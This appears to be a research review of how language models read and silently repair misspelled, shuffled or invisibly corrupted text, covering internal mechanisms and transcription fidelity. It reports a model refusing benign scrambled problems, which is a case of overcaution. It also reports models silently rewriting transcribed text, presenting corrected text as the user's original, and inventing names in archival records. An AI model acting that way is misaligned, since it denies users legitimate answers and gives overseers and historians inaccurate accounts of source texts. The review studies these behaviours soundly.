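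Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how often different words, such as "form" and "from", become identical when their letters are sorted alphabetically. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, sorting all but the first and last letters made 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words (0.12%) identical to another word. Sorting all the letters did so for 13,904 words (1.27%).

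Those percentages understate how often a reader meets collisions, because they count each word once, however common it is. When every letter can move, even "from", "who", "how", "with" and "there" collide with other words. Multiplying the number of ambiguous words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences with the end letters fixed and 36 million without. The corpus contains roughly 100 million words, so about a third of them are ambiguous under full shuffling, though many of the alternatives are as obscure as "whit".

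Context is usually enough to identify an ambiguous word. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each ambiguous word and compared the probabilities that BERT, an early language model trained to fill in blanks, gave the possible originals. BERT gave the right word the highest probability 96.6% of the time when the end letters were fixed and 97.0% when they weren't. When the original was "form" and the alternative was "from", it was right 99.7% of the time. It was much less accurate with words that fit similar sentences, and identified "spectre" correctly only 39.1% of the time when the alternative was "sceptre".

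This task was easier than reading scrambled text because BERT was given a clean sentence around the blank, while a model reading a fully shuffled problem has to recover the context as well. For a pair such as "with" and "whit", always choosing the more common word would also work almost every time. The result shows how a model could use letters to narrow a whole vocabulary to two or three candidates and context to choose among them, but it does not establish that any particular model works this way.

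Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch. One learned from ordinary Wikipedia text, one from text with the inner letters of longer words sorted, and one from text with all the letters of those words sorted. They averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 on a standard set of language tests. After four times as much training, the version with sorted inner letters reached 0.709, nearly matching the ordinary version, which had no extra training, while the fully sorted version stayed at 0.694. The researchers conclude that sorting the inner letters hides information that a model can learn to recover, whereas sorting every letter destroys some of it. All the gaps are small, so both kinds of sorting must leave most of the information in place.

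Invisible characters can reduce accuracy only if the model has difficulty ignoring them, and regular noise is easier to ignore. Zhuo and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when they inserted the same invisible character throughout, but only 2.2% when they drew at random from a set of 256.

Qwen3-30B solved fewer damaged problems when more damaged text came before them. With one invisible character after each visible one, it solved 43.4% of the problems. The score fell to 37.0% when the researchers put a short, irrelevant story before the problem and damaged that too, and to 28.9% with a longer story. The stories had almost no effect on clean problems. This suggests that the model wasn't using a fixed rule, such as skipping every second character, which would work equally well on long and short texts.

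### Writing out a clean copy

Zhuo and colleagues also counted how often a model wrote out a clean version of the problem as it worked. With Qwen3-30B's help, they sorted the model's own answers into three groups. These are the results for one invisible character after each visible one:

| What the answer contained | Share of answers | Solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy | 22.4% | 93% |
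| A copy with mistakes or omissions | 44.9% | 28% |
| No clean copy | 32.7% | 33% |

Visible rewriting appeared in 67.3% of the answers, but two-thirds of the rewritten copies were faulty. In one, a robe that takes bolts of fibre became a robot that takes balls. Answers with a faulty copy were wrong at least as often as answers with no copy.

Rewriting was more common when the damage was visible. In the shuffled versions, at most 1% of answers lacked a clean copy, whatever the proportion of shuffled words. When 30% of eligible words contained four errors each, 2.6% of answers lacked one. This rose to 38.2% when every eligible word contained four errors, probably because the model could make out too little of the text to copy it. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that rewriting is less natural when the damage is invisible, since the text seems to need no correction.

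Models differ greatly in how often they try to write a clean copy of the damaged text. Llama-3.1-70B did so in only about 5% of its answers to problems with invisible characters. It solved only 10.0% of those problems, so it mostly left out the copy because it couldn't understand the text.

The counts for Qwen probably understate how often it wrote out the meaning it recovered. Its instructions were in Chinese, and the researchers counted answers that went straight to a Chinese translation as having no clean copy, even though a monitor able to process Chinese could have read them.

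Writing a copy of the problem may improve a model's answer, or models may simply copy the problems they already understand. Changing the instructions tests this better than comparing answers with and without a copy. When the researchers told Qwen to remove the invisible characters first, it attempted a copy in 99.5% of answers, and its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. With one worked example instead, its accuracy reached 78.8%. Llama's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 16.2% with the instruction and to 50.8% with the example. Both the instruction and the example revealed what was wrong with the text, so some of the gain may have come from that information rather than from the copying.

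Zhuo and colleagues tested whether rewriting shuffled text helps Qwen solve problems by telling it either to rewrite each problem or not to. With half the eligible words shuffled, Qwen solved 60.5% of problems with neither instruction, 64.6% when told to rewrite and 56.6% when told not to. With all of them shuffled, both instructions lowered the score from 40.7% to about 35%. Rewriting therefore helps somewhat with moderate damage, but if the model obeyed the instruction not to rewrite, it could recover most of what it needed without writing it down.

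The copies also suggest that the model recovers a word before writing it. When given "the" with an invisible character after each letter, Qwen wrote "the" as a single token, without first listing the letters. It did this even when the worked example spelled out the clean text one character at a time.

### Damage that no reader can undo

Light damage can do more harm than heavy damage if it falls in the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues changed one word in ten, using either neighbouring-key typos or swaps of two adjacent characters. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 84.5% of the clean GSM8K problems, 70.6% with the typos and 56.9% with the swaps. It solved 84.0% when "um" or "you know" was added instead. The models in this study were much smaller than DeepSeek-Reasoner, but they also had to deal with damaged numbers, which Zhuo and colleagues had excluded.

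If a swap turns 48 into 84, the result is still a valid number, and usually nothing else in the problem reveals the error. When a swap affected a number, models that had solved the clean version got the damaged one wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it affected only words. Zhu and colleagues then took problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and damaged either that sentence or an equally long relevant part. Accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points when the irrelevant sentence was damaged and by 21.0 points when the relevant part was.

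If a swap turns 48 into 84 in a mathematics problem, a model that gives the answer for 84 has read the text correctly. No reader could recover the 48 without another copy of the problem or a clue elsewhere in it. This may be why swaps did more harm than wrong keys in the mathematics test, although shuffling usually preserves more information than substitution. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, where the answer seldom depends on one number, swaps were slightly less harmful than wrong keys for all four open models.

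A small typing error can damage much more of the text in Japanese than in English. People usually type Japanese by spelling out the sounds in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) gives the example of "sanka" ("participation"). If someone types "sanak" instead, the software may produce a meaningless mixture of Japanese characters and a stray "k".

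The researchers damaged about 10% of the eligible characters or words in 384 multiple-choice questions, left the answer options clean, and gave the questions to 11 models. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% with swapped keystrokes and to 54.2% with wrong ones. Since guessing alone would produce 25%, wrong keystrokes removed almost a fifth of the models' accuracy above chance. The effect varied by test. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 94.5% to 78.1% on common-sense questions with swapped keystrokes.

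Replacing a word with another that sounds the same barely affected the scores, which averaged 60.5%. One question asked which Nintendo console had an eight-button controller "as of 2024". The error replaced the word for "currently" with the identically pronounced word for "original sin", and the models could still answer. They may have recovered the intended word from its sound or from the rest of the sentence, or they may have ignored the wrong word, since the question makes sense without it. The small loss is good evidence that the damage did not matter for these questions, but much weaker evidence that the models repaired it.

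Korean letters combine into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in individual letters reduced the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B more than missing spaces did. This fits the pattern in English, since text without spaces still contains all its letters.

### Stronger models from 2026

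Ordinary typos still lowered the scores of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026 before its GPT-6 models. Zhu and colleagues gave it 100 questions from each of four tests, again damaging one word in ten. Without reasoning, its average score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong-key typos and to 85.8% with swapped letters. With reasoning set to high, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8% with wrong-key typos and to 81.8% with swapped letters.

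Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because an early misreading carries through a longer chain of steps. Their evidence is weak because each test had only 100 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can change the result. On one test, the version without reasoning scored three points higher with swapped letters than with clean text. Zhuo and colleagues mostly found that reasoning helped. It raised Qwen3-30B's score from 48.2% to 61.6% with typos in 30% of eligible words and from 43.4% to 57.5% with the lightest invisible damage, though it slightly lowered the score when every eligible word was shuffled.

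GPT-5.4 did far better on text that looks much more damaged. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) transformed problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Some were mild, such as adding double negatives. Others reversed the letters of every word, mixed two problems together one character at a time, or wrote the text into a grid. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of only 3%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 8%. Two of the open models lost around half their accuracy.

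All these transformations were reversible, and the researchers told the models exactly how to undo each one except the double negatives. GPT-5.4 also used its highest reasoning setting. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can follow a decoding rule. With a typo, the model has to work out for itself what changed, sometimes without the information it needs to do so. Strong performance on the benchmark does not imply that a model would recognise the same scrambling without being told.

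Even with the rule, Gemini's accuracy depended on the layout. It solved 99% of the problems from the 2024 competition when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when the text ran up and down the columns. The characters were the same, but the column layout put neighbouring letters of a word far apart in the sequence the model received.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52% on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety filters wrongly flagged the strange formatting as an attack. The benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so Claude's score is a poor measure of how much of the text it could read.

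Evidence from other subjects is more limited. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a one-letter error in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions, as a step towards testing how well models serve people without a lawyer. Accuracy generally fell, but by different amounts for the three models tested, perhaps enough to change their ranking. These results are preliminary and might change with larger samples.

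### What people and models can each read

A human reviewer would understand a text full of invisible characters better than Llama-3.1-70B did, and might not suspect that anything was wrong.

The strongest models probably read fully shuffled text better than people do, though how much better is uncertain. Zhuo and colleagues describe such text as almost unreadable to humans, but did not test this on people. A patient person could probably solve many of the words as anagrams. Wrong and missing letters trouble both people and models, because both have to guess the original letters from what remains.

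It is hard to say how large each advantage is because the studies measure different things. Reading research usually measures speed, and a person who reads 36% more slowly may still understand everything. Model tests measure accuracy, usually without a comparable time limit. Moffett and Dhingra's task is an exception, because people and models had to restore the same words, but it dates from the era of GPT-4 and Llama 2. None of the 2026 studies tested people and models on the same texts.

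## Where in the model the repair happens

Given the letters of "the" with invisible characters between them, Qwen wrote the word as a single token, so it apparently put the word together somewhere in its layers. Researchers can look for where this happens by translating the model's internal vectors back into words, which shows what information the vectors contain. They can also switch off part of the calculation and see whether the answer changes, which is better evidence of what the model uses.

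### One misspelled word

*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a blog post for an AI safety course, examines misspelled words such as "comptuer" in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. The tokenizer splits "comptuer" into "com", "pt" and "uer". Tao, Friedland and Kong found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) that changing a single character disturbs the token sequence far more than deleting a whole word.

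Attention adds information only from earlier positions, so only the vector for the last piece, "uer", can contain information from all three. Researchers therefore look for the whole word in that vector.

Attention combines information from the pieces of a word. Each layer has several attention heads, which separately calculate how much to draw from each earlier position. One head in Llama's first layer moves information from earlier pieces of a word to later ones. When a blogger asked the model what "comptuer" means, it answered that the word meant a computer, a machine for calculations. With that head switched off, it answered that the word was a verb meaning to be part of something.

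The feed-forward layer, which transforms each vector separately, then turns the gathered information into a vector closer to the one for "computer". Later layers combine this vector with the rest of the sentence, and the model calculates the first token of its answer.

The head seems to pass on a trace of the previous piece of a word, before the model has formed the whole word. The tokenizer split "ewather", a misspelling of "weather", into "ew" and "ather". When the blogger translated what the head had added at "ather" into words, most began with "w", such as "weld" and "wallet".

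This evidence comes from one small model, and the blogger's systematic test used only words with their first two letters swapped, with almost no context. Larger studies support the main steps but disagree about some details.

### The inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed that a language model has an "inner lexicon", a store of words it uses to identify a word from its pieces. This lexicon would be larger than the tokenizer's list of tokens because it would include words that have no token of their own.

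The first experiment tested whether Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, distinguishes real words from nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real ones. A simple probe on the last piece's vector was right 89% of the time in the 13th layer. It was right only 61% of the time on the second-to-last piece, so the model was responding to a complete word and not just to pieces that often occur together.

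The researchers took the vector from the last piece of a multi-token word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice, to find out which word the vector represented. With vectors from the fifth to seventh layers, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. Most words were readable after three to five layers, and some took up to 15. About 23% never became readable, perhaps because the inner lexicon lacks them or because the model represents some of them in a form that this test cannot detect.

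Kaplan and colleagues took words that normally have a single token and misspelled them by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. They then checked which word in the model's vocabulary the vector for the last token of each misspelling most resembled. They ran the same check on correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats".

| Input | Matched the original word at the best layer | Matched it in at least one layer |
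|---|---|---|
| Correct word, unusual pieces | over 80% | 93% |
| Misspelled word | about 40% | 66% |

Inputs with wrong letters and inputs split into unusual pieces were both most readable around the middle of the network. Wrong letters make detokenization much less reliable, but the model seems to handle both in the same layers.

In two-piece words, the last piece drew heavily on the one before it in the first two or three layers, and very little after that. The whole word usually appeared in the output of a feed-forward layer before it appeared in the vector that passes from layer to layer. When the researchers removed the feed-forward outputs that carried the whole word, the share of split words they could read fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs made little difference.

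The model also uses the words it rebuilds. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked for the capitals, Llama 2 answered 88% correctly. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random feed-forward outputs, and to 41% when they removed the ones that carried the country's name.

### How attention and feed-forward layers divide the work

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested what attention and the feed-forward layers each contribute to the repair. They split single-token words into pieces and compared the last piece's vector, near the end of the network, with the vector of the intact word. Some splits gave much closer matches than others. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity (where 1 means the vectors point the same way) was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

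Because both words end in the same piece, the difference must come from the piece before it. The researchers copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output in the second layer closed 53% of the gap on average, more than any other component. In ordinary two-word phrases it closed only about 6%, so second-layer attention matters much more for joining pieces than for connecting separate words.

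For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", by contrast, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output in the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines that information with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all 12 models they tested. Longer words take more layers, and their middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last.

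Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about what the feed-forward layer does. They reason that if the layer looked words up one by one, gradually strengthening its output should make the word appear suddenly. Instead, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength. They conclude that the layer blends the pieces continuously rather than retrieving a stored entry. The test doesn't settle the matter, because a stored entry added at half strength might also have half the effect. Kaplan and colleagues already describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word, so the two accounts are closer than the word "lexicon" suggests.

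A probe can also predict from an early vector whether the reconstruction will succeed. Busigin and Pinter trained one on the third layer of Llama 2 to distinguish the best-reconstructed fifth of words from the worst-reconstructed fifth. Given one word from each group, it would rank them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in sentences. It would probably do worse on the middle 60%, which they left out. They suggest using such probes to flag misread words before a model finishes its answer. But they tested only correctly spelled words, so it is unknown how well the probe would predict failures caused by typos.

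The number of layers needed to join the pieces of a word depended on position encoding, which is how a model represents each token's position. Models that encode the distance between tokens did most of the joining within one to five layers, while those that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that encoding distance makes it easier for a head to find the piece immediately before the current one, but they have not tested this explanation. Position encoding might also affect how well a model reads shuffled text, in which only the letters' positions are wrong. This is also a hypothesis, because the study included no shuffled words and a model that joins pieces in fewer layers does not necessarily join them more accurately.

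### One letter at a time

Splitting a word into single letters removes its usual tokens but keeps its spelling. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this to multiple-choice questions and looked for the original tokens in the internal vectors of three open models. Depending on the model and the test, between 51% and 97% of the tokens became readable in at least one layer.

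The researchers then removed the part of each vector that corresponded to the recovered word. Accuracy fell sharply when they began in the early layers but hardly changed when they began later, presumably because the model had already used the word to interpret the sentence. Blocking attention between a word's letters had a similar effect, and blocking it in the first five layers also left fewer words readable.

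Early recovery seems to matter more than total recovery. In the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were readable, but removing them did a lot of damage. Most of the others became readable later, when removing them made little difference. On one set of school science questions, 70% of the tokens were readable at Llama's best layer and only 54% at Qwen2.5-7B's, but Llama lost 36 percentage points of accuracy when given the text letter by letter, while Qwen lost two. So a word that researchers can read in a model's vectors may have appeared too late to help, and a model may understand text even when researchers can recover only half the words.

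### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) looked for parts of a model that respond to a misspelling itself, not just to the unusual pieces the tokenizer splits it into. The researchers gave ten open models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined. For example, "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". They used only definitions that the model could solve without typos. Then they inserted stray characters to produce misspellings such as "youneg", which a tokenizer might split into "you" and "neg". For comparison, they split the correctly spelled word into the same number of pieces, such as "y" and "oung".

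A neuron here is a single number calculated inside a feed-forward layer. The researchers scored each one as follows:

typo score = average activity on misspelled text − the higher of its averages on clean text and split text

They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons", then switched them off. These are the percentages of definitions that three of the models solved before and after:

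| Model | Clean definitions | Misspelled definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 → 84 | 86 → 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 → 83 | 94 → 80 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 → 92 | 95 → 82 |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed these scores by no more than two points, so the typo neurons are important. But they don't work only on typos. In six of the ten models, switching them off lowered accuracy by more percentage points on clean definitions than on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also help with general grammar or word structure.

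The results for attention heads are weaker. The heads whose behaviour changed most tended to spread their attention more widely when the text contained a typo. Switching them off did less harm than switching off random heads in the two larger Gemma models, but slightly more in the smallest.

Tsuji and colleagues distinguish local context, the nearby pieces of text, from global context, the wider text. All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, and the researchers think these neurons use global context to fix typos. Gemma also had many in its early layers, and Llama and Qwen had many in their late layers. The researchers think local context matters more in early and late layers. They base this division mainly on earlier research into what different layers do. Their experiments did not test it directly, because they did not vary the amount of context.

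A neuron or head that responds strongly to a typo may not be helping to repair it. One head in Gemma 2 9B normally responds to sentence boundaries, and the researchers think typos simply disrupt it. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the parts that fix typos from the parts that typos disrupt. In the two larger Gemma models, more of the neurons that responded strongly to typos were in the early layers when the model got the answer wrong than when it got it right.

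### Letters or context?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, did vary the context. They scrambled the inner letters of long words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and replaced some or all of the other words in the sentence with underscores. They then measured how well three Llama models reconstructed the word with what they call the Semantic Reconstruction Score, or SemRecScore. At each layer, it is the cosine similarity between two vectors:

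SemRecScore = (original · scrambled) ÷ (‖original‖ × ‖scrambled‖)

"Original" is the vector of the intact word, and "scrambled" is the vector of the last piece of the scrambled word. The dot multiplies the vectors together, and the double bars give their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. To check that the score reflected the model's behaviour, the researchers compared different degrees of scrambling. When one version of a word scored lower than another, the model's predictions for the text that followed usually differed more from its predictions after the intact word.

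In the lowest layer, the model's representations of even lightly scrambled words bore no relation to those of the original words. The similarity score rose to nearly 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing context barely changed these results, even for the most heavily scrambled words. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that models rely mainly on a word's form, whereas people use context when the letters are not enough.

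This conclusion is probably too broad. All the scrambled words had at least ten letters and kept their first and last ones, and Sperduti and Moreo found that very few English words become ambiguous under those conditions. If the letters of "relatinioshp" fit only one word, the model doesn't need context to identify it. A fairer test would include pairs such as "except" and "expect", which have the same first, last and inner letters. The score also misses some uses of context. Llama processes text from left to right, so words after the scrambled one cannot affect that word's vector, although they can affect how the model interprets the sentence later.

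These limits may explain why Tsuji and colleagues give context a larger role. They tested whether a model could solve a whole definition, while Wang and colleagues measured the vector of a single scrambled word. A model could recover a scrambled word mostly from its letters and still use the sentence to choose between candidates or work around one it failed to recover.

Wang and colleagues also found heads that attend strongly to the word's own tokens, and more of them became active as scrambling increased. They interpret these heads as specialised for reading word form. But each intact word was a single token, while each scrambled word was several, so some of the increase may come from having more tokens to attend to. Comparing the scrambled words with correctly spelled words split into the same number of tokens, as Tsuji and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

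### Is there a dedicated repair mechanism?

A model might have a dedicated mechanism for detecting and correcting misspellings. A simpler explanation is that the process the model always uses to combine tokens into words still works when some of the tokens are wrong. If there is a dedicated mechanism, switching it off should impair the reading of misspelled words but not of correctly spelled words that have several tokens.

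None of these studies found a component dedicated to repairing typos. Switching off the head in *Tracing Typos in LLMs* had no noticeable effect on clean text, but this doesn't show that the head only handles typos, because most common words are a single token and would have given it little to do. The blogger describes it as a general head for merging pieces, which also works on rare words. Tsuji and colleagues' typo neurons also matter for clean text, and Kaplan and colleagues found that misspelled words and oddly split ones become readable in roughly the same layers.

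Ordinary word-building still needs a way to handle wrong letters, because joining "you" and "neg" gives "youneg" rather than "young". Sperduti and Moreo note that training data probably includes natural misspellings, so a model may have learned common ones as alternative spellings. This would require no separate corrector, but it would not explain how models read random scrambles they are unlikely to have seen.

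Invisible characters may require a different mechanism, because the model has to ignore tokens as well as join them. In an earlier version of *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo and colleagues found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that attended mostly to the visible characters. They also inserted a visible "A" after every character, which reduced another Qwen model's score on the mathematics problems to 3.2%. The tokenizer had often fused the "A" with a neighbouring letter. When the researchers gave every character its own token, the score was no longer unusually low. Models seem to skip unwanted characters much more easily when those characters have their own tokens.

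The evidence suggests that models repair corrupted text mainly through ordinary word-building, though it is not entirely clear what else helps. If so, a developer could not remove this ability without also making the model worse at reading rare words and names.

### Repair before the answer begins

A model processes the whole request through all its layers before it calculates the first token of its answer. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, the recovered words were in the vectors for the input text. The model can therefore repair a word before it writes anything, and then use the word's meaning without ever writing it. This means that a corrected word's absence from the output does not show that the model failed to repair it.

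In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a third of the misspelled words did not match the original in any layer, so we can't assume that a model has silently repaired a given word.

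## When a repair is silent

Suppose someone types the robe problem with one garbled word, asking how many "lotbs" the robe takes, and the model answers correctly. The operator keeps a log of the request, any reasoning and the answer. How much a person can learn about the repair from that log depends on what the model wrote.

| What the model writes | Example | What a person learns from the log |
|---|---|---|
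| A comment on the damage | "I'm assuming 'lotbs' means 'bolts'. The answer is 3." | That the text was damaged, and how the model read it |
| A clean version, without comment | "The robe takes 2 bolts of one fibre and 1 of the other, so 3." | How the model read the text, but the change shows only in a comparison with the request |
| Corrected text presented as the original | "You asked how many bolts it takes." | Something false about what the user typed, unless the person checks the request |
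| Only the answer | "3" | Nothing direct about how the model read the text |

The model reports the repair only in the comment, so the other repairs are silent. Some are easier to detect than others. A clean copy, for example, is easy to compare with the request if the log contains both. Presenting corrected text as the original does the most harm when the original is a paper page that nobody will look at again.

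A repair can also be silent to a user but visible to a monitor. This happens when the model mentions the typo in its reasoning but not in its answer, and only the monitor sees the reasoning.

### Copying a damaged page

Transcription is the clearest test of silent repair because, when someone wants an exact copy of a text, every correction is an error. Fixing the typos in a question, by contrast, usually helps the person who asked it.

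*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a calculus quiz in which a student wrote "3 + 2 = 6". The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, to transcribe the handwriting. They report that the model corrected the work as it copied, but stopped when told not to correct mathematical errors or typos. Anyone marking a corrected copy could give credit for a line the student never wrote.

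*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* tested 15 programs that turn pictures of pages into text. Two were traditional character-recognition programs, which work from the shapes of characters and use essentially no information about which text is likely. The other 13 were vision-language models, which take in an image and write text one token at a time, as a chatbot does. Five of these specialised in transcription and eight were general-purpose.

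The researchers took 1,455 single-page texts from the web in English, Chinese and Korean, and changed about 5% of the characters. They shuffled letters within words (turning "standard" into "sdanartd") or replaced letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord") or random ones ("xkpmewqi"). They didn't shuffle the Chinese texts, because Chinese has no spaces between words. Then they made a sharp image of each damaged page. Every character was legible, and the correct transcription was the damaged text. They asked the general-purpose models for all the text on the page and did not mention the damage.

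They sorted errors on the altered words into four categories:

- **Rewritten:** the output matches the original, undamaged word.
- **Close:** the output is within two single-character changes of the damaged word, as in an ordinary misreading.
- **Moderate:** the output is further away but shares at least half its characters with the damaged word.
- **Wrong:** the output is unrelated to either version.

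The traditional programs never restored an original word. On shuffled English words, rewriting accounted for 8% to 59% of the specialised models' errors and 0% to 46% of the general-purpose models' errors. These are percentages of the errors, which were uncommon, although the researchers describe them as percentages of all altered words. Multiplying each percentage by the model's error rate gives a rough estimate of what share of the shuffled words it restored.

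| Program | Type | Shuffled words copied wrongly | Errors that were rewritings | Shuffled words restored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General-purpose | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General-purpose | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General-purpose | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

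Even InternVL copied about nine in ten shuffled words correctly, and Gemini-3-Flash was as faithful as the traditional programs. Silent correction in transcription is therefore uncommon, at least when the print is clear. It could still matter in a legal or medical archive. A test page had about 44 shuffled words, so olmOCR would have silently corrected about one per page.

The study's broader measure, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words on the page. Damage raised it by up to 6.9 percentage points for general-purpose models, 3.4 for specialised ones and less than 0.8 for traditional programs in English. Much of that increase was not repair, because the models also made more errors on unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba, got 0.4% of words wrong on clean pages and 2.9% of the unaltered words wrong on pages with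 shuffled ones.

In a separate test, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B for that word alone. It restored 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but none of the random strings, which had no recognisable original. It restored 8% to 10% of shuffled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more, even though longer shuffled words usually have fewer possible originals. According to the researchers, shuffling changes the model's internal representation of a long word more, so the representation no longer matches a familiar word and the model copies what is printed.

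Telling two of the models to copy everything exactly, including mistakes in the text, reduced the extra errors caused by damage by roughly 30% to 50%. It also slightly increased their errors on clean pages. Switching on reasoning as well made little further difference. Neither model wrote any substantial reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning log would have revealed the corrections.

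### Greek editions and Uruguayan archives

A higher error rate does not always mean more repair. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs on Ancient Greek and Arabic. This study also used clearly printed damaged text and counted any departure from it as an error. Reordering whole words had little effect. The heaviest letter scrambling raised the median share of wrong characters in Greek by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 2.8 to 6.1 points for the traditional programs. The Arabic results had the same pattern.

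The researchers note that the models may have been repairing the text or may have had more trouble with unfamiliar strings. The second explanation probably matters more here, because the heaviest scrambling moved letters between words throughout a sentence. A model would have had to solve a sentence-long anagram to restore the original.

Their results on real scans are more relevant to whether a repair is silent, because a reader will notice a nonsense word but may not question a real one. When vision-language models misread a Greek word, they wrote another real Greek word 27% of the time, compared with 17% and 21% for the two traditional programs. In Arabic, the figure was 45%, compared with 22% and 34%.

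However, a model that writes a real but incorrect word may not have guessed it from context. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability of each token with and without the image. olmOCR relied less on the image when it substituted a whole word than when it confused a letter or two. Qwen3-VL-8B relied on the image more when it substituted a whole word, so it seems to have been using the image even when it wrote the wrong word.

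*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) examines transcriptions of 175 documents from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, which historians and human rights investigators use as evidence. The researchers instructed the models to preserve spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read the page. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate of the 17 systems tested, at 1.7%. Yet it corrected the misspelling "avejas" and kept another, "permamentes" (for "permanentes", "permanent"). Someone who checked only "permamentes" would conclude that the model had preserved the original spelling.

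Some of the other changes were more serious. Models replaced people's names with other people's, and one country with another, mostly where the original was clearly legible. They also added names to lists. Given a patch of page with no readable text to repair, most of the models shown invented plausible words instead of writing "[ilegible]", and different models invented different words. Gardella and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate kinds of error and did not measure how often each occurred, so the examples show that such changes happen but not that they are common.

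### Sentences with an unlikely meaning

A sentence can contain an apparent slip even if every word is spelled correctly, as in "The mother gave the candle the daughter". In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave sentences like this to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, then asked it questions such as whether the daughter had received something.

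ChatGPT's answers departed from the literal meaning for 74% of the implausible sentences and 3% of the plausible ones. Among the implausible sentences, the rate was 92% when a "to" seemed to be missing and 56% when there seemed to be an extra one. ChatGPT, like people, treated a dropped word as a more likely error than an added one, but it repaired the sentences considerably more often than the people in Gibson and colleagues' experiment. Vicuna, an open model of the time, departed from the literal meaning for 37% of the plausible sentences, so its answers are weak evidence about repair.

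In another experiment, Cai and colleagues told the models to answer "wrong" if a question contained a false detail, and gave them an example. One question asked which comic strip features Snoopy, "a black and white cat", though Snoopy is a dog. Even with this instruction, ChatGPT reported the error in only 13% of such questions, and in 17% when the false word was further from the truth, such as "mouse". But a model that doesn't report an error may not have detected it, and these results date from the first months of ChatGPT.

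Newer models can still misread strange sentences, especially when they have another task to do. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) interleaved sentences with sums, word by word, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". The model had to answer a question about the sentence, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail. In one version it also had to solve the sums, in another it could ignore them, and in a third there were no sums. The researchers wrote the odd sentences on purpose, so they counted the literal reading as correct.

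They measured how much more the models relied on plausibility when they had to do arithmetic:

extra reliance = (plausible accuracy − implausible accuracy, with arithmetic) − (the same gap without it)

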